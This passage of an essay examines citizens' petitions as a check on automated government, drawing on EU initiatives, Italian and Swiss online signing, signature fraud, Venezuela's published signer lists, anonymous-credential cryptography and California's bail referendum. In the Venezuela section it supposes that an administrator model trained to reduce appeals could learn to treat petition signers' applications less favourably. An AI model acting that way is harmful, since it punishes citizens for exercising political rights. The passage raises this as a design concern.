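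The organisers sued, arguing that the Commission had not properly justified its refusal and that the refusal had denied Parliament and the Council any chance to take a position. They lost in the General Court in 2018 and in the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in December 2019. Under the final judgment, *Puppinck*, the Commission must hear the organisers, examine their proposal and explain its decision, but it may choose not to propose a law because the treaty only allows citizens to invite a proposal.

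The litigation over the Minority SafePack initiative tested the Commission's powers at the start and end of the procedure. In 2013 the organisers submitted 11 proposals to protect national and linguistic minorities, including measures on regional languages and culture, and the Commission refused to register any of them. In 2017 the General Court annulled the refusal because the Commission had not explained which proposals were outside its powers, or why. The Commission then registered nine, and the organisers gathered over 1.1 million signatures.

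Parliament supported the initiative in a resolution of December 2020. The following month the Commission declined to propose a law on any of the nine points, arguing that it lacked the power to act on some and that existing rules and programmes covered the rest. The organisers sued again, but the General Court upheld the decision in 2022 and the Court of Justice did so in 2025. Twelve years after their first application, they had won the right to ask for legislation but had obtained none. The Commission soon afterwards also rejected an initiative on funding for national regions. In *A heavy blow to direct democracy*, the European Free Alliance, a party of regional and minority movements, called the two outcomes disappointing for millions of signers.

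The courts have thus been stricter about registration than about the final reply. A court can compare a proposal with the treaties to decide whether it is within the Commission's powers, but it has much less basis for judging the Commission's claim that a new law is unnecessary. Brandt finds that judges have concentrated on whether the Commission gave reasons and have left the policy choice to the Commission.

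*Puppinck* left open what happens when the Commission agrees to act and then does not, a question raised by a case now in progress. The initiative "End the Cage Age", which gathered about 1.4 million signatures, asked for an end to cages for hens, sows, calves and other farm animals. In June 2021 the Commission promised to propose a law by the end of 2023. It completed an impact assessment and a public consultation but never published a proposal.

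The organisers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, and in March 2024 they took the Commission to the General Court. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry because the matter was before the court. In 2026 the organisers were still pursuing the case, according to The ECI Campaign's *ECI Day 2026* (2026), and the Commission had not made a proposal.

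If the organisers win, signers might be able to enforce a dated promise in a reply. That would help them, but it might make the Commission more cautious about promising anything. Requiring every reply to include a timetable would reduce this problem, because the Commission could not avoid the obligation by being vague.

### Whether signers should be able to compel a proposal

The ECI Campaign reports that its director, Carsten Berg, told a 2026 workshop that the organisers of all 11 successful initiatives before "My Voice, My Choice" were disappointed with what followed. Campaigners who want a ban will usually be disappointed with anything less, and Berg's group wants stronger rules. But the disappointed organisers include those of Right2Water, who did get a law.

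Brandt's more specific criticism is that, in the ten cases, an initiative had most influence when it suited policies the Commission was already pursuing. When it did not, the Commission pointed to the limits of its powers or postponed the decision through studies and consultations. Ten cases are too few to separate these causes reliably, and Brandt already knew the outcomes when choosing the categories. But the number of signatures clearly did not decide the outcome, since the initiative with the most signatures got nothing.

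This is a serious weakness for an automated government. People would petition against an objective because they disagreed with the operator's priorities, and a duty to answer seems to achieve least then. It works better when the authority has overlooked something it would be willing to fix.

The Commission defends the instrument partly by saying that it works. In March 2026 it cited better access to safe drinking water and openness about food safety studies as "tangible outcomes" (European Commission, 2026). It had proposed the law on openness in April 2018, only six months after the organisers of "Ban Glyphosate" submitted their signatures. The proposal did not include the ban, their main demand, but it did address their complaint about secrecy.

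The other part of the defence is the balance between institutions. The Commission can also refuse requests for proposals from Parliament and the Council. If a million signatures could compel a proposal, 0.2% of the population would have a power that the elected Parliament lacks. Those signers may not be typical of the EU. Germany supplied 28% of the signatures for the first 14 successful initiatives, though it has less than a fifth of the EU's people. Brandt, though critical of the results, thinks the Commission should weigh each initiative against the interests of people who lack the means to organise one.

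This is a good argument against letting signers write the law, but it is weaker against letting them force a debate, because Parliament and the Council could still reject any proposal the Commission had to make. It is weaker still when Parliament has already sided with the signers, as it did over Minority SafePack. An automated administrator's operator would have even less claim to a veto, since it would have no voters to represent. One solution would be to let the operator refuse a petition only if an elected body agreed.

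A duty to give reasons would still be useful if a general assurance were not enough to satisfy it. Otherwise, the operator could tell petitioners that the traffic software "already takes injuries into account", which is true of any weight above zero. To answer them properly, the operator would have to run the software with the weight they proposed and publish the change in delays and injuries. If it still refused to adopt that weight, petitioners could see which consequences it considered unacceptable and take those figures to the voters.

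## Online signing in Italy and Switzerland

In September 2021, an Italian campaign to legalise growing cannabis at home collected 500,000 signatures in a week, almost all of them online. A Swiss initiative committee has 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures, and does so largely on the street. If people can sign from home in a minute, more petitions, and possibly different ones, will reach a threshold that was set for paper signatures.

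### What a threshold measures

The traditional defence of gathering signatures by hand is that it tests a campaign's commitment and organisation as well as its number of supporters. A campaign that can keep volunteers at market stalls all winter has shown that some people care a great deal, and that it is organised enough to fight a referendum.

Collectors, however, put in most of that effort. A passer-by who signs at a stall spends about a minute on it and may do so only to be polite. Paper thresholds therefore test the commitment of a few hundred collectors or, in California, of whoever pays them. Online signing removes most of the collectors' work.

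Raising the threshold does not restore the old test. Suppose a country has five million voters and a threshold of 100,000 signatures, and everyone has heard of two petitions. One would give disability more weight in the benefits software, and the other would stop the software from sending reminders on Sundays. Suppose also that only people who care greatly will sign if it takes real effort, but that everyone who agrees will sign if it takes a minute.

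| Petition | Care greatly | Care a little | Signatures with effort | Signatures in a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 3% | 7% | 150,000 | 500,000 |
| Sunday reminders | 0.5% | 30% | 25,000 | 1,525,000 |

If signing takes effort, only the disability petition qualifies. Both petitions qualify once signing is easy, but if lawmakers then raise the threshold to a million signatures, only the petition about reminders does. The higher threshold favors mild, widespread agreement, which puts small groups with a serious complaint at a disadvantage.

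### Italy: half a million signatures in a week

Article 75 of the Italian constitution lets 500,000 voters, or five regional councils, demand a referendum to repeal all or part of a law. Unlike a veto referendum, it can be used against a law that has been in force for decades. Petitioners can delete words but not add any. A similar right against an optimiser would let them remove an aim from the formula but not add one.

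Until 2021, campaigners in Italy had three months to collect signatures on paper, and voters had to sign in front of a notary, a councillor or another official who could certify them. The UN Human Rights Committee found in 2019 that these rules unreasonably restricted citizens' rights. In July 2021 Parliament allowed people to sign online with an electronic identity. Campaigns had to use private providers until the Ministry of Justice opened a free state platform in July 2024.

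| Petition | Signatures submitted | Time to reach 500,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia, 2021 | over 1.2 million, about a third online | most of the summer | Constitutional Court refused it |
| Cannabis, 2021 | about 630,000 | one week | Constitutional Court refused it |
| Regional autonomy, 2024 | about 1.3 million | under two weeks | Constitutional Court refused it |
| Citizenship, 2024 | about 637,000 | about three weeks | Failed for lack of turnout in June 2025 |

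The cannabis campaign collected signatures faster than town halls could certify that the signers were voters, so the government gave it an extra month.

Italy's Constitutional Court rules on the admissibility of a referendum question only after the campaign has submitted its signatures. In February 2022 it refused the euthanasia question because the repeal would have left too little protection for human life, especially that of vulnerable people. The next day it refused the cannabis question, which it read as also legalising the growing of plants used for hard drugs, in breach of international obligations. The organisers disputed that reading. In January 2025 the Court refused the question on a law giving regions more autonomy. It had struck down much of that law a few weeks earlier and considered that voters could no longer tell what the question was about.

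More than three million signatures thus went to questions that never reached a ballot. The Court could have examined the first two texts before anyone signed them. Checking every proposal that early would waste judges' time on petitions that attract nobody. Ruling once a petition has a tenth of the required signatures would avoid both problems, and online signing makes it easy to tell when a petition gets there.

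The citizenship petition went to a vote on 8 and 9 June 2025. It proposed cutting the time foreigners must live in Italy before applying for citizenship from ten years to five. Italians also voted on four labour law questions, for each of which the country's largest trade union federation had gathered about a million signatures. About 65% of voters supported the citizenship change and nearly 90% supported the labour questions, but all five failed because turnout was about 30%, below Italy's 50% quorum. Parties in the governing coalition had encouraged people not to vote.

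The union spent months on its petitions and the citizenship campaign a few weeks, but both fell short of the quorum. This is weak evidence about whether slow petitions have deeper support, because voters received all five questions together and many probably came for only one. Italy's two requirements are now far apart. A petition needs signatures from half a million people, or 1% of the electorate, while the quorum requires more than 25 million to vote.

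### Whether to raise the number

After the June votes Antonio Tajani, the foreign minister and leader of the centre-right party Forza Italia, called for a higher signature requirement. Growth in the electorate is an argument for raising it even without online signing. Half a million signatures represented about 1.7% of the electorate in 1948, and keeping that share would now take about 880,000. Switzerland's fixed requirement has also shrunk as a share of its electorate.

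Neither the cannabis petition nor the citizenship petition reached 880,000 signatures, but both campaigns had little reason to keep collecting once they were safely past the present threshold, and nobody knows how many more people would have signed. Most proposals on the state platform remain far below that threshold, even though signing is easy. A higher threshold would also be hardest on campaigns whose supporters are old or poor and less likely to have an electronic identity.

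In 2016, Italian voters rejected a constitutional reform that would have lowered the quorum for referendums backed by 800,000 signatures, from half the electorate to half the turnout at the last parliamentary election. Under that rule, the 2025 labour questions would have needed a turnout of about 32%, and would have narrowly missed it. The reform's approach seems fairer than just raising the signature threshold, because petitioners get a lower quorum in return for the extra signatures.

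### Forged signatures on Swiss paper

Switzerland's experience suggests that collecting signatures on paper also carries a risk of fraud. In September 2024 the Tamedia newspapers reported that companies hired to collect signatures had forged them on a large scale. Communes can check a signer's address and date of birth but not the signature itself, according to Swissinfo's *‘Signatures scam’ reveals cracks in Swiss system*.

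There were signs of forgery among the signatures for a Swiss initiative on the supply of medicines. The committee submitted 112,335 signatures, and the Federal Chancellery found 3,626 of them invalid. Of these, 3,308 came from the canton of Geneva, where a check of ten initiatives had found only 35. A member of the committee said that forensic analysis had found many entries in the same handwriting. Swissinfo's *Thousands of fake signatures flagged in Swiss people’s initiative* adds that some companies had collected signatures without a contract and then tried to sell them to committees.

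Committees tend to hire companies that collect signatures for pay when they are running out of time. SwissCommunity's *Signature fraud shocks Switzerland* describes one company that reportedly collected 10,000 signatures in a month at 4.50 francs each. Collectors who are paid per signature earn money for every invented name that passes the check.

Police searched several of the companies in January 2026. Prosecutors were then investigating about 30,000 suspicious signatures for around 20 initiatives, as Reuters reported in *Switzerland probes suspected forgery of signatures for popular initiatives* (2026). That averages about 1,500 per initiative, enough to matter only in a close case. Federal Chancellor Viktor Rossi has said there is no reliable evidence that forgeries brought any petition to a vote, according to Swissinfo's *Measures against Swiss ‘signatures scam’ appear to have an effect*.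 But the 30,000 include only the signatures that somebody noticed, and the fraud is hard to trace because collectors do not have to identify themselves and many live abroad.

The obvious remedy is to ban paid collection, as the canton of Neuchâtel did in 2021, but the Federal Council refused to let that ban cover national petitions. The Senate also rejected a ban on 21 September 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate rejects ban on commercial signature collection for referendums* (2026). The government had called a ban "disproportionate and ineffective" when an earlier proposal failed in 2021, and said that committees were responsible for fair methods, as The Swiss Times reports in *Ban on paid signature collection rejected in 2021*. A ban would also favour parties and unions, which have members to send out, over new groups that have only money, but that does not justify letting collectors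 remain anonymous.

The authorities have tightened the checks instead. Since October 2025 the Chancellery has enforced an old rule that signers must write their own names by hand. The Chancellerie fédérale explains in *Attestation des signatures qui ne comportent pas le nom et les prénoms* that forgery is easier to commit and harder to detect when somebody else fills in everything except the signature. But in many families one member fills in the form for the others to sign, and the boxes are too narrow for some people whose disabilities make writing difficult. Daniel Graf of the Foundation for Direct Democracy complained in Swissinfo's *Switzerland cracks down on fake referendum signatures* that the rule was aimed at ordinary citizens, not the companies. In November 2026 the government reported that its measures were working, while a foundation said that in one year officials had struck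 out about 10,000 signatures they would once have accepted (Bernet 2026, *Bundesrat meldet Erfolg gegen «Unterschriften-Bschiss»*).

Two initiatives failed in 2026 when their signatures were counted. One, which would have eased planning rules for solar power plants, had too many invalid signatures (Swissinfo, *Invalid signatures halt Swiss vote to ease solar power plant rules*, 2026).

The other, on genetically modified food, ended in a dispute over missing paper signatures. The committee says it submitted 104,015 certified signatures. The Chancellery counted about 98,200, of which some 96,400 were valid, and a recount put the valid total at about 96,200. After asking more than 240 communes, the committee claimed that they had certified at least 5,000 signatures that the Chancellery never counted. If so, and if nearly all of those were valid, the initiative had just over 101,000 valid signatures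 and should have gone to a vote. Swissinfo reported in *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails* that the committee filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown. It had earlier accused a company of mixing up its lists with those of other campaigns, according to World Radio Switzerland's *GMO initiative goes to signature recount*. Neither side can easily prove how many paper signatures were delivered, but an online system could give every signer a receipt and the committee a running total.

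### Swiss trials with online signing

The canton of St. Gallen planned to begin Switzerland's first trial of online signing in spring 2026. Its platform checks each signer against the electoral register to block ineligible people and repeat signatures. The trial is to last seven years, and campaigns may collect at most half of their signatures online, according to Swissinfo's *First Swiss platform for digital signature collection presented*. A cantonal referendum needs 4,000 signatures, so at least 2,000 must be collected on paper. Under the original plan, the cantonal government could have raised the online share to 75% by decree.

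The cap is a compromise with people who wanted a higher threshold. Benedikt van Spyk, the canton's state secretary, said nobody yet knew whether electronic signatures were easier to collect, and that "we now need experience" to decide, as Swissinfo reports in *Swiss canton wants to test collection of electronic signatures for initiatives*. The cap is sensible for a trial because it still partly tests campaigners' ability to organise, and it leaves the required number of signatures unchanged until there is evidence for changing it. However, half the signatures remain as easy to forge or lose as before.

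At national level, the two Swiss chambers agreed in June 2026 on a law that allows time-limited trials of online signing, restricted to certain places if necessary. The Federal Council was to decide at the end of 2026 whether to start one, according to Netzwoche's *Gesetzliche Grundlage für E-Collecting ist bereit für die Schlussabstimmung* (2024), which the magazine has since updated. The Senate had wanted future signature collection to be online only, but the House of Representatives insisted that people also be able to sign by hand.

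The Swiss government does not expect online signing to cause a dramatic rise in initiatives. Italy's experience suggests this is optimistic, at least for popular causes. In Swissinfo's *Could digital collection of signatures lead to more initiatives in Switzerland?*, the political analyst Mark Balsiger says he expects more initiatives and thinks parties and associations that already have large databases of email addresses and phone numbers will benefit most. The Social Democrats and the Swiss Farmers' Association have said they are open to changing the signature threshold.

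A French case suggests that a campaign can manage without such a database. In July 2025 a student started a petition on the National Assembly's website against the Duplomb law, which would have allowed a banned pesticide back into use. More than two million people signed within weeks, after logging in with a state-approved identity. Clavaud and Gariazzo study the petition as a citizens' mobilisation in *Pétition contre la loi Duplomb* (2026), partly using social media data. But the subject suited social media unusually well. A petition about how a benefits system weighs income against disability might not spread as easily, and its organisers could well need Balsiger's lists.

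### What AI changes

AI makes every stage of a petition easier. A language model can turn a complaint into a legal clause in minutes, which helps people who cannot afford a lawyer. It can also write separate appeals for pensioners, tenants and parents, answer each person's doubts in conversation, and invent fake supporters.

People faked public support well before language models were good at it. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old student had used software to submit another 7.7 million opposing repeal,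 under made-up names.

Those fakes were fairly easy to spot because so many used the same few texts, but language models can word each one differently. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas heaters, and its board voted the plan down. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that the comments had come through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered advocacy platform. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed writers, at least three said they knew nothing about the messages. The board may have had other reasons for its vote, and three denials don't show how many comments were false. The staff had no quick way to find out because anyone could comment under any name.

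A trigger that used electronic identity would have stopped most of this. The system would check that each signer exists, is eligible and has signed only once, so a campaigner would gain nothing by generating a million names. Some abuse would remain, since people can lend or sell their login, and a relative can sign for somebody who never uses a computer. Such abuse is harder to carry out on a large scale than printing names.

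Electronic identity checks do not prevent AI from persuading real people to sign. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had participants talk to AI models that argued for a candidate or a policy. The models moved opinion in three national elections more than political advertisements usually do, and strongly affected Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

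Both experiments recruited people who had agreed to a conversation. Most voters would close the window, so a real campaign would have a smaller effect. But a campaign to trigger a review needs signatures from only 1% or 2% of the electorate, and it can take people straight from the online conversation to the signing page.

A signature is still legitimate if a campaign persuaded the person to sign. Campaigners have always tried to change minds, and an authority that could discard signatures won by persuasion could discard any petition. The serious worry is inequality between the campaigns, especially if the operator campaigns too. An operator that runs the benefits system knows who depends on it and what they fear losing, and could use that knowledge to talk them out of signing. The rules should forbid the operator from using administrative data this way.

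A delay would filter out some hasty signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about two-fifths of the persuasive effect remained after a month. Suppose a petition needs 100,000 signatures and gets 120,000, half of them from people whom a chatbot has just persuaded. If the system asked everyone to confirm a month later, and only two-fifths of the persuaded group did so, the total would fall to 84,000 even if all the other signers confirmed, and the petition would fail. In practice, many of the other signers would forget to confirm, so sincere signatures would be lost too. The system could instead count silence as continued support and let people withdraw with one click, which would keep more of the sincere signatures but also more of the hasty ones.

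## Venezuela: when the government under challenge holds the list of signers

In May 2004 about 1.2 million Venezuelans learned that their signatures on a petition to remove President Hugo Chávez would count only if they came forward to confirm them. By then a legislator had posted the signers' names online. Human Rights Watch's *Political Discrimination* reports that the health minister had also said doctors who signed would lose their jobs, though he retracted this the next day.

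Venezuela's 1999 constitution lets voters demand a recall, which is a vote on whether an elected official should leave office early. Petitioners need signatures from 20% of registered voters, compared with 10% to challenge a law, and must wait until half the official's term has passed. Chávez reached that point in August 2003. The signatures then had to be collected and checked, and the vote held, within a year, because if voters removed him after 19 August 2004, his vice-president would finish the term without a new election.

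### A count that took more than 100 days

Chávez's opponents had already petitioned for a vote twice, according to *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009). In November 2002 they gathered almost 1.6 million signatures for an advisory vote, but the Supreme Court ruled that the electoral council that accepted the signatures had not been legally constituted. In February 2003, 2.8 million people signed a recall petition in one day. A new council appointed by the Supreme Court rejected the petition because the signers had signed before the midpoint of Chávez's term.

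For the third petition, the council designed the forms and set the dates. Over four days starting on 28 November 2003, about 3.4 million people signed and left a thumbprint, well above the 2,436,083 required. Chávez alleged "megafraud" before the signing ended.

The Carter Center, an American organisation that monitors elections, observed every stage. According to its report, *Observing the Venezuela Presidential Recall Referendum* (2005), the council had 30 days to check the signatures but took more than 100, and it added new tests partway through. To save time, many collectors had filled in voters' names and identity numbers, leaving voters only to sign and give a thumbprint. The council's own observers had not objected. In February 2004 the council's five directors voted three to two that signers should have written these details themselves, which put more than 900,000 signatures in doubt.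 Some staff also examined thumbprints with magnifying glasses, although there was no database to compare them with.

The council finally accepted 1,910,965 signatures, rejected 375,241 and declared 1,192,914 doubtful. The organisers therefore needed 525,118 of the doubtful signers, or 44%, to confirm their signatures within three days. Pro-government parties urged signers to "repent" and withdraw their names, and more than 90,000 did. The Carter Center objected because the signers' names and the partial count were both public, so anyone who wanted to stop the petition knew whom to pressure and roughly how many withdrawals it would take.

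The count stopped after the three days ended. In *Trip Report by Former U.S. President Jimmy Carter on Venezuela* (2004), Carter writes that he went to the council's offices and found the computers idle and the two opposition directors shut out. When he raised this with Chávez over supper, Chávez telephoned the council's president, and data were moving again before Carter left the palace. The call helped the petitioners, but an independent count should not have depended on the president they wanted to remove.

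The final total was 2,553,051 signatures, 116,968 more than necessary. Venezuelans voted on 15 August 2004, four days before the cut-off, and 59% chose to keep Chávez. The Carter Center found that the result reflected the will of the voters. The delay may still have helped him. Many polls in 2003 had shown him losing a recall, but by the summer of 2004 the economy was recovering and the government was spending more on clinics, schooling and food for poor districts.

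The council had some excuse, since it was new, had no referendum law to follow, and had reason to check for fraud because the two sides distrusted each other so deeply. Both sides had also initially accepted its directors as fairly balanced. But the council's formal independence evidently gave petitioners little protection once the directors could change the rules during the count.

### From a petition to a database

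In January 2004 Chávez told the council that he had authorised the legislator Luis Tascón to obtain copies of the signed forms. Tascón posted the names on his website, ostensibly so that people could check whether someone had forged their signature. Signers had reason to be nervous even before this, because a billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not".

Maisanta, a program covering all 12.4 million registered voters, soon followed the "Tascón list". A user typed in a voter's identity number and saw whether the voter had signed the third petition, their address, and whether they took part in certain government social programmes. Its makers had combined the petition with the government's administrative records. Hsieh and colleagues date the program to spring 2004 and Human Rights Watch to the 2005 election campaign, but both report that officials used such lists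 widely after the recall vote.

Some dismissals are well documented. In March 2004 the National Council of Frontiers, a government agency, dismissed the four of its 22 employees who had signed. One kept his job after insisting that somebody had misused his identity card and promising to withdraw his name. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in 2018 that the state had dismissed the other three in reprisal for signing. Days before the recall vote, the electoral council also removed volunteers from local election boards and told them in writing that it was because they had signed.

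Chávez told employers in April 2005 to "bury" the list. The extent of the discrimination is harder to establish from individual cases. COHA (2008), a research group on Latin America, published a letter in which academics accused Human Rights Watch of making sweeping allegations on scant evidence, such as one man's account of his aunt being refused medicine.

### What signing cost

Hsieh and colleagues had better evidence, because they could use the list itself. They matched voters in Maisanta to respondents in Venezuela's national household survey by birth date, sex and parish, which gave them 145,937 people surveyed between 1997 and 2006. They then compared the gap between signers and non-signers before and after officials began using the database. If G is the signers' average earnings minus the non-signers', the estimated effect is

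G after the recall vote − G before the petitions

Before the petitions, signers earned about 10% more than non-signers, partly because they were older and better educated. The gap was stable until 2004. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5% relative to non-signers', and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. In the version Hsieh and colleagues published in 2011, the fall in employment is 1.3 points.

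People who signed the third petition lost about 9% of their earnings, while those who had signed only the earlier petitions had no measurable loss. This is the study's most persuasive result, because Maisanta recorded only the third petition. Signers also became less likely to work in the public sector and more likely to work informally, without job security.

The researchers tested whether an economic shock to the kinds of people who signed could have produced a similar pattern. They found no matching fall in earnings among non-signers who had more schooling or who worked in the occupations and industries where signers were common.

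The study has limits. The survey lost track of so many households that the researchers had to compare groups from year to year instead of following the same people. They could not observe employers looking people up. People who signed the third petition, after the president's warnings, may also have been more outspoken opponents, whom officials would have recognised without a database. If the government gave signers' jobs to non-signers, the change in the gap between the groups combines the signers' loss with the non-signers' gain. The estimates are also imprecise. Judging by the standard errors in the 2009 version, the fall in earnings could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, and the fall in employment anywhere from close to zero to three percentage points.

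### The 2016 petition that never reached a vote

In March 2016 the opposition began a recall petition against Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro. The council required two rounds of signatures, first from 1% of registered voters and then from 20%. For the second round, organisers would have had three days to collect 3.9 million signatures, according to the Morning Star's *Venezuela*.

The timetable had already defeated much of the recall's purpose. In August the council's president said that the second round might take place in late October. A recall vote would follow about 90 days later, in late January 2017. Caracas Chronicles' *Tibisay Drives a Stake Through the Heart of the 2016 Maduro Recall* (2016) points out that this was just too late for a new election, so even a successful recall would have made Maduro's vice-president the president.

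The second round, which required signatures from 20% of voters, did not take place either. The Venezuela Blog reports that on 20 October criminal courts in five states annulled the first round almost simultaneously, and the council suspended the petition the same day, citing alleged fraud. WOLA, a human rights organisation in Washington, argued that these courts had no authority over the council and that the constitution did not oblige it to obey them. The disputed signatures came only from the 1% round, and the council could have checked them again instead of suspending the petition.

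### Keeping the names and the count away from the operator

Hsieh and colleagues describe the choice facing a potential signer with a simple condition. Let T be how much the person values signing, P the punishment and π the chance that the government survives to impose it. The person signs only if

T > π × P

Suppose someone earns 30,000 a year and expects signing a petition to cost them 5% of that, or 1,500, if the government survives, which is 60% likely. The expected cost is 900 a year. If they would gain 240 a year from a fairer benefits formula, they have good reason not to sign, especially since one signature is unlikely to decide the outcome. Under these conditions, the number of signatures depends on people's courage as well as their support for the petition, and people who rely on the government for their income have the most to lose by signing.

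Venezuelan officials had to look people up in the list of signers, but an automated administrator could take a signature into account in every decision about housing, tax or benefits, possibly without anyone ordering it to. If engineers trained a model to keep appeals down and its data included petitions, it might learn that signers complain more often and treat their applications less favourably. The safest rule is to never give the administrator the signers' names.

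Hiding the names from the public but not from the operator could make matters worse. Hsieh and colleagues could measure the retaliation because they had the list. If only the operator had it, outsiders could not repeat their study, and signers would find it hard to prove why they had lost a job or a benefit.

The operator of an automated government should not verify signatures. Even the European Commission leaves that job to national authorities. An automated government would need a separate counting body with its own copy of the electoral register, made before the petition opens, and rules that nobody can change once signing starts. It would also need protection against delay, since the Venezuelan council could have defeated either petition by delay alone. If the count overran its deadline, the petition could qualify automatically. That might let through an occasional petition with too few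 valid signatures, but the result would only be a review or a vote.

### The case for public lists

The strongest argument for publishing signers' names is that it exposes fraud, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Doe v. Reed* (2010). The case arose after Washington state expanded the benefits of registered domestic partners, including same-sex couples, in 2009. Opponents submitted more than 137,000 signatures to put the law to a veto referendum, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Other groups requested the names under the state's public records law, and the petition's sponsors sued to keep them secret.

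The Court ruled for disclosure, with only Justice Clarence Thomas dissenting. It reasoned that officials will miss some invalid signatures and that the public can find them. People may discover that someone forged their name or that a collector misled them about what they were signing. The ruling covered petitions in general, so signers of a particular petition could still block disclosure by showing that it would probably lead to threats, harassment or reprisals. Thomas thought the state could prevent fraud without publishing names, and EPIC's *Supreme Court Permits Disclosure of Petitioner Signatures* (2010) notes that he pointed to techniques that would protect privacy.

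Human Rights Watch takes a similar view to the majority. In its view, publishing the Venezuelan list was not wrong in itself and could have made the process more transparent, but using the list to discriminate was wrong. The Carter Center advised against any system that produces a public list of people who have signed against the government.

For an automated government, the Carter Center's advice seems better. The American exception requires signers to show the danger beforehand, but the worst reprisals in Venezuela came after publication, when nobody could take the names back. Forgery, a real problem on Swiss paper petitions, is also much harder when signers use an electronic identity, and a private lookup that shows people only their own record would catch many of the remaining forgeries. The lookup would not help journalists who want to ask a sample of signers what a collector told them,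 which is a drawback of secrecy.

### Proving eligibility without giving a name

Cryptography offers a way to check signatures without a list of names. An anonymous credential is a digital token that proves its holder belongs to a group, such as eligible voters, without showing which member they are. *A transparent referendum protocol with immutable proceedings and verifiable outcome* (2019) traces the idea to the cryptographer David Chaum in 1985. *Coconut* (2018) describes a petition that works roughly as follows:

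1. A voter's phone creates a secret number.
2. The voter proves their identity to several authorities. They certify the secret number without seeing it, much as an official could sign a paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The voter does this once and can use the credential for every later petition.
3. To sign a petition, the phone combines the secret number with a public number belonging to that petition. It sends the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the result comes from a certified secret but reveals nothing else about it.
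4. Anyone can check the proofs and count the different results.

The third step also prevents people from signing twice. In a toy version, the phone raises the petition's number to the power of the voter's secret number, divides the result by 23 and sends the remainder. If the petition's number is 5 and the secret is 6, the result is 5⁶, or 15,625, and the remainder is 8. If the voter signs again, the phone sends another 8 and the system rejects it. For a different petition with the number 7, the remainder is 4, so nobody can tell that the same person signed both. Real systems use numbers so large that no one can feasibly work back to the secret.

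Several authorities must act together to issue a credential, so one dishonest authority cannot invent voters. *Coconut E-Petition Implementation* (2018) describes a working version in which a dishonest authority could leak who was eligible to sign, but not who signed. If only activists got credentials, however, the list of eligible signers would identify likely opponents. The government should therefore issue a credential to every voter by default, perhaps with the identity card.

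*SeCritMass* (2024) proposes a compromise between secret and public lists. Signatures stay encrypted until their number reaches the threshold, and then everyone can read all the names. This protects people who sign a petition that falls short of the threshold, and nobody has to be the first to sign publicly. It would not have protected the Venezuelan signers, because their petition passed the threshold and their government was able to punish people in very large numbers.

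None of these schemes can detect a falsified electoral register. An operator that controls the register can add people who don't exist or remove people who do, and the cryptographic checks will still pass. Dividing the work among five authorities doesn't help if the operator runs all five. Courts, local councils and opposition parties could each run one, and publish how many credentials they have issued in each district for comparison with the census.

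The phone is another weak point. An operator that also runs the signing website could record which device connected and when. An employer could demand an employee's phone, use the secret number on it to recalculate the result for a petition, and check whether that result appears among the published signatures. Voting in a booth prevents this because voters leave with nothing that can prove how they voted. Signers could get similar protection by using a machine in a public library or town hall, with a credential that never leaves a sealed card, but they would have to travel there instead of signing in a minute by phone.

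## Two public algorithms stopped by petition: bail in California and school hours in Boston

In January 2019 a legally binding petition suspended a Californian law that would have replaced cash bail with computerised risk scores. Just over a year earlier, Boston parents had used an online petition to fight a planned school timetable that optimisation software had helped to produce. Their petition had no legal force, but the city dropped the timetable 15 days after publishing it.

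### What the bail law would have changed

An accused person in California can often leave jail before trial by depositing money as bail, which the court returns when the case is over. People who cannot afford the deposit can pay a bail bond company a nonrefundable fee, usually about 10% of the bail, to put it up for them. If bail is $50,000, a rich defendant gets the whole sum back, while a poorer one loses about $5,000 or stays in jail.

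Governor Jerry Brown signed Senate Bill 10, known as SB 10, in August 2018. It would have ended cash bail in October 2019. Under the text in Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 25, Replace Cash Bail with Risk Assessments Referendum (2020)*, jails would have released most people arrested for misdemeanours within 12 hours. For other people, public employees would have run a risk assessment tool, which compares a person's record with those of earlier defendants and estimates the chance that they will miss a court date or commit another crime. The result would have put each person in one of three groups:

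- Low risk: staff release the person without asking a judge.
- Medium risk: staff release or hold the person under the local court's rules.
- High risk: the person stays in jail until a judge decides.

People arrested for violent felonies, among others, would have had to wait for a judge whatever their score.

In the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 25*, part of the official voter guide, supporters wrote, "Computer algorithms don't make the decisions, judges do." This accurately described court hearings, where the algorithm's score would only have advised the judge. But in the first day or so after an arrest, the score would largely have determined who was released.

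A score has no effect until somebody decides how high is too high. Let p be the estimated chance that a released person will miss court or reoffend, H the harm if that happens, and D the harm of keeping the person in jail until trial. On this reasoning, officials should hold someone only if

p × H > D

The cut-off for p is therefore D ÷ H. If officials think a missed hearing or a new crime is five times as bad as jailing someone before trial, they should hold everyone whose estimated risk is above 20%. If they think it is ten times as bad, the cut-off falls to 10%, and more people stay in jail even though the software's estimates have not changed. This ratio is an objective, like the weight on injuries in traffic software. SB 10 left the cut-offs to a panel of four experts and three judicial officers, whom the Chief Justice would have chosen. Voters could only keep or repeal the whole law,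 not change the cut-offs.

### The bail industry's petition

Opponents filed a veto referendum the day after Brown signed the law. The American Bail Coalition, a trade association, organised the campaign.

Californians have 90 days after a law is signed to collect signatures against it. The attorney general did not approve the petition for circulation until 10 September, which left 77 days. The campaign hired a petition company and filed 576,822 signatures after 71 days, or about 8,100 a day. It needed 365,880, and officials estimated from a sample that 81% of those filed were valid. The drive cost $2.78 million, or $7.59 per required signature, about half the figure for initiatives on the 2024 ballot.

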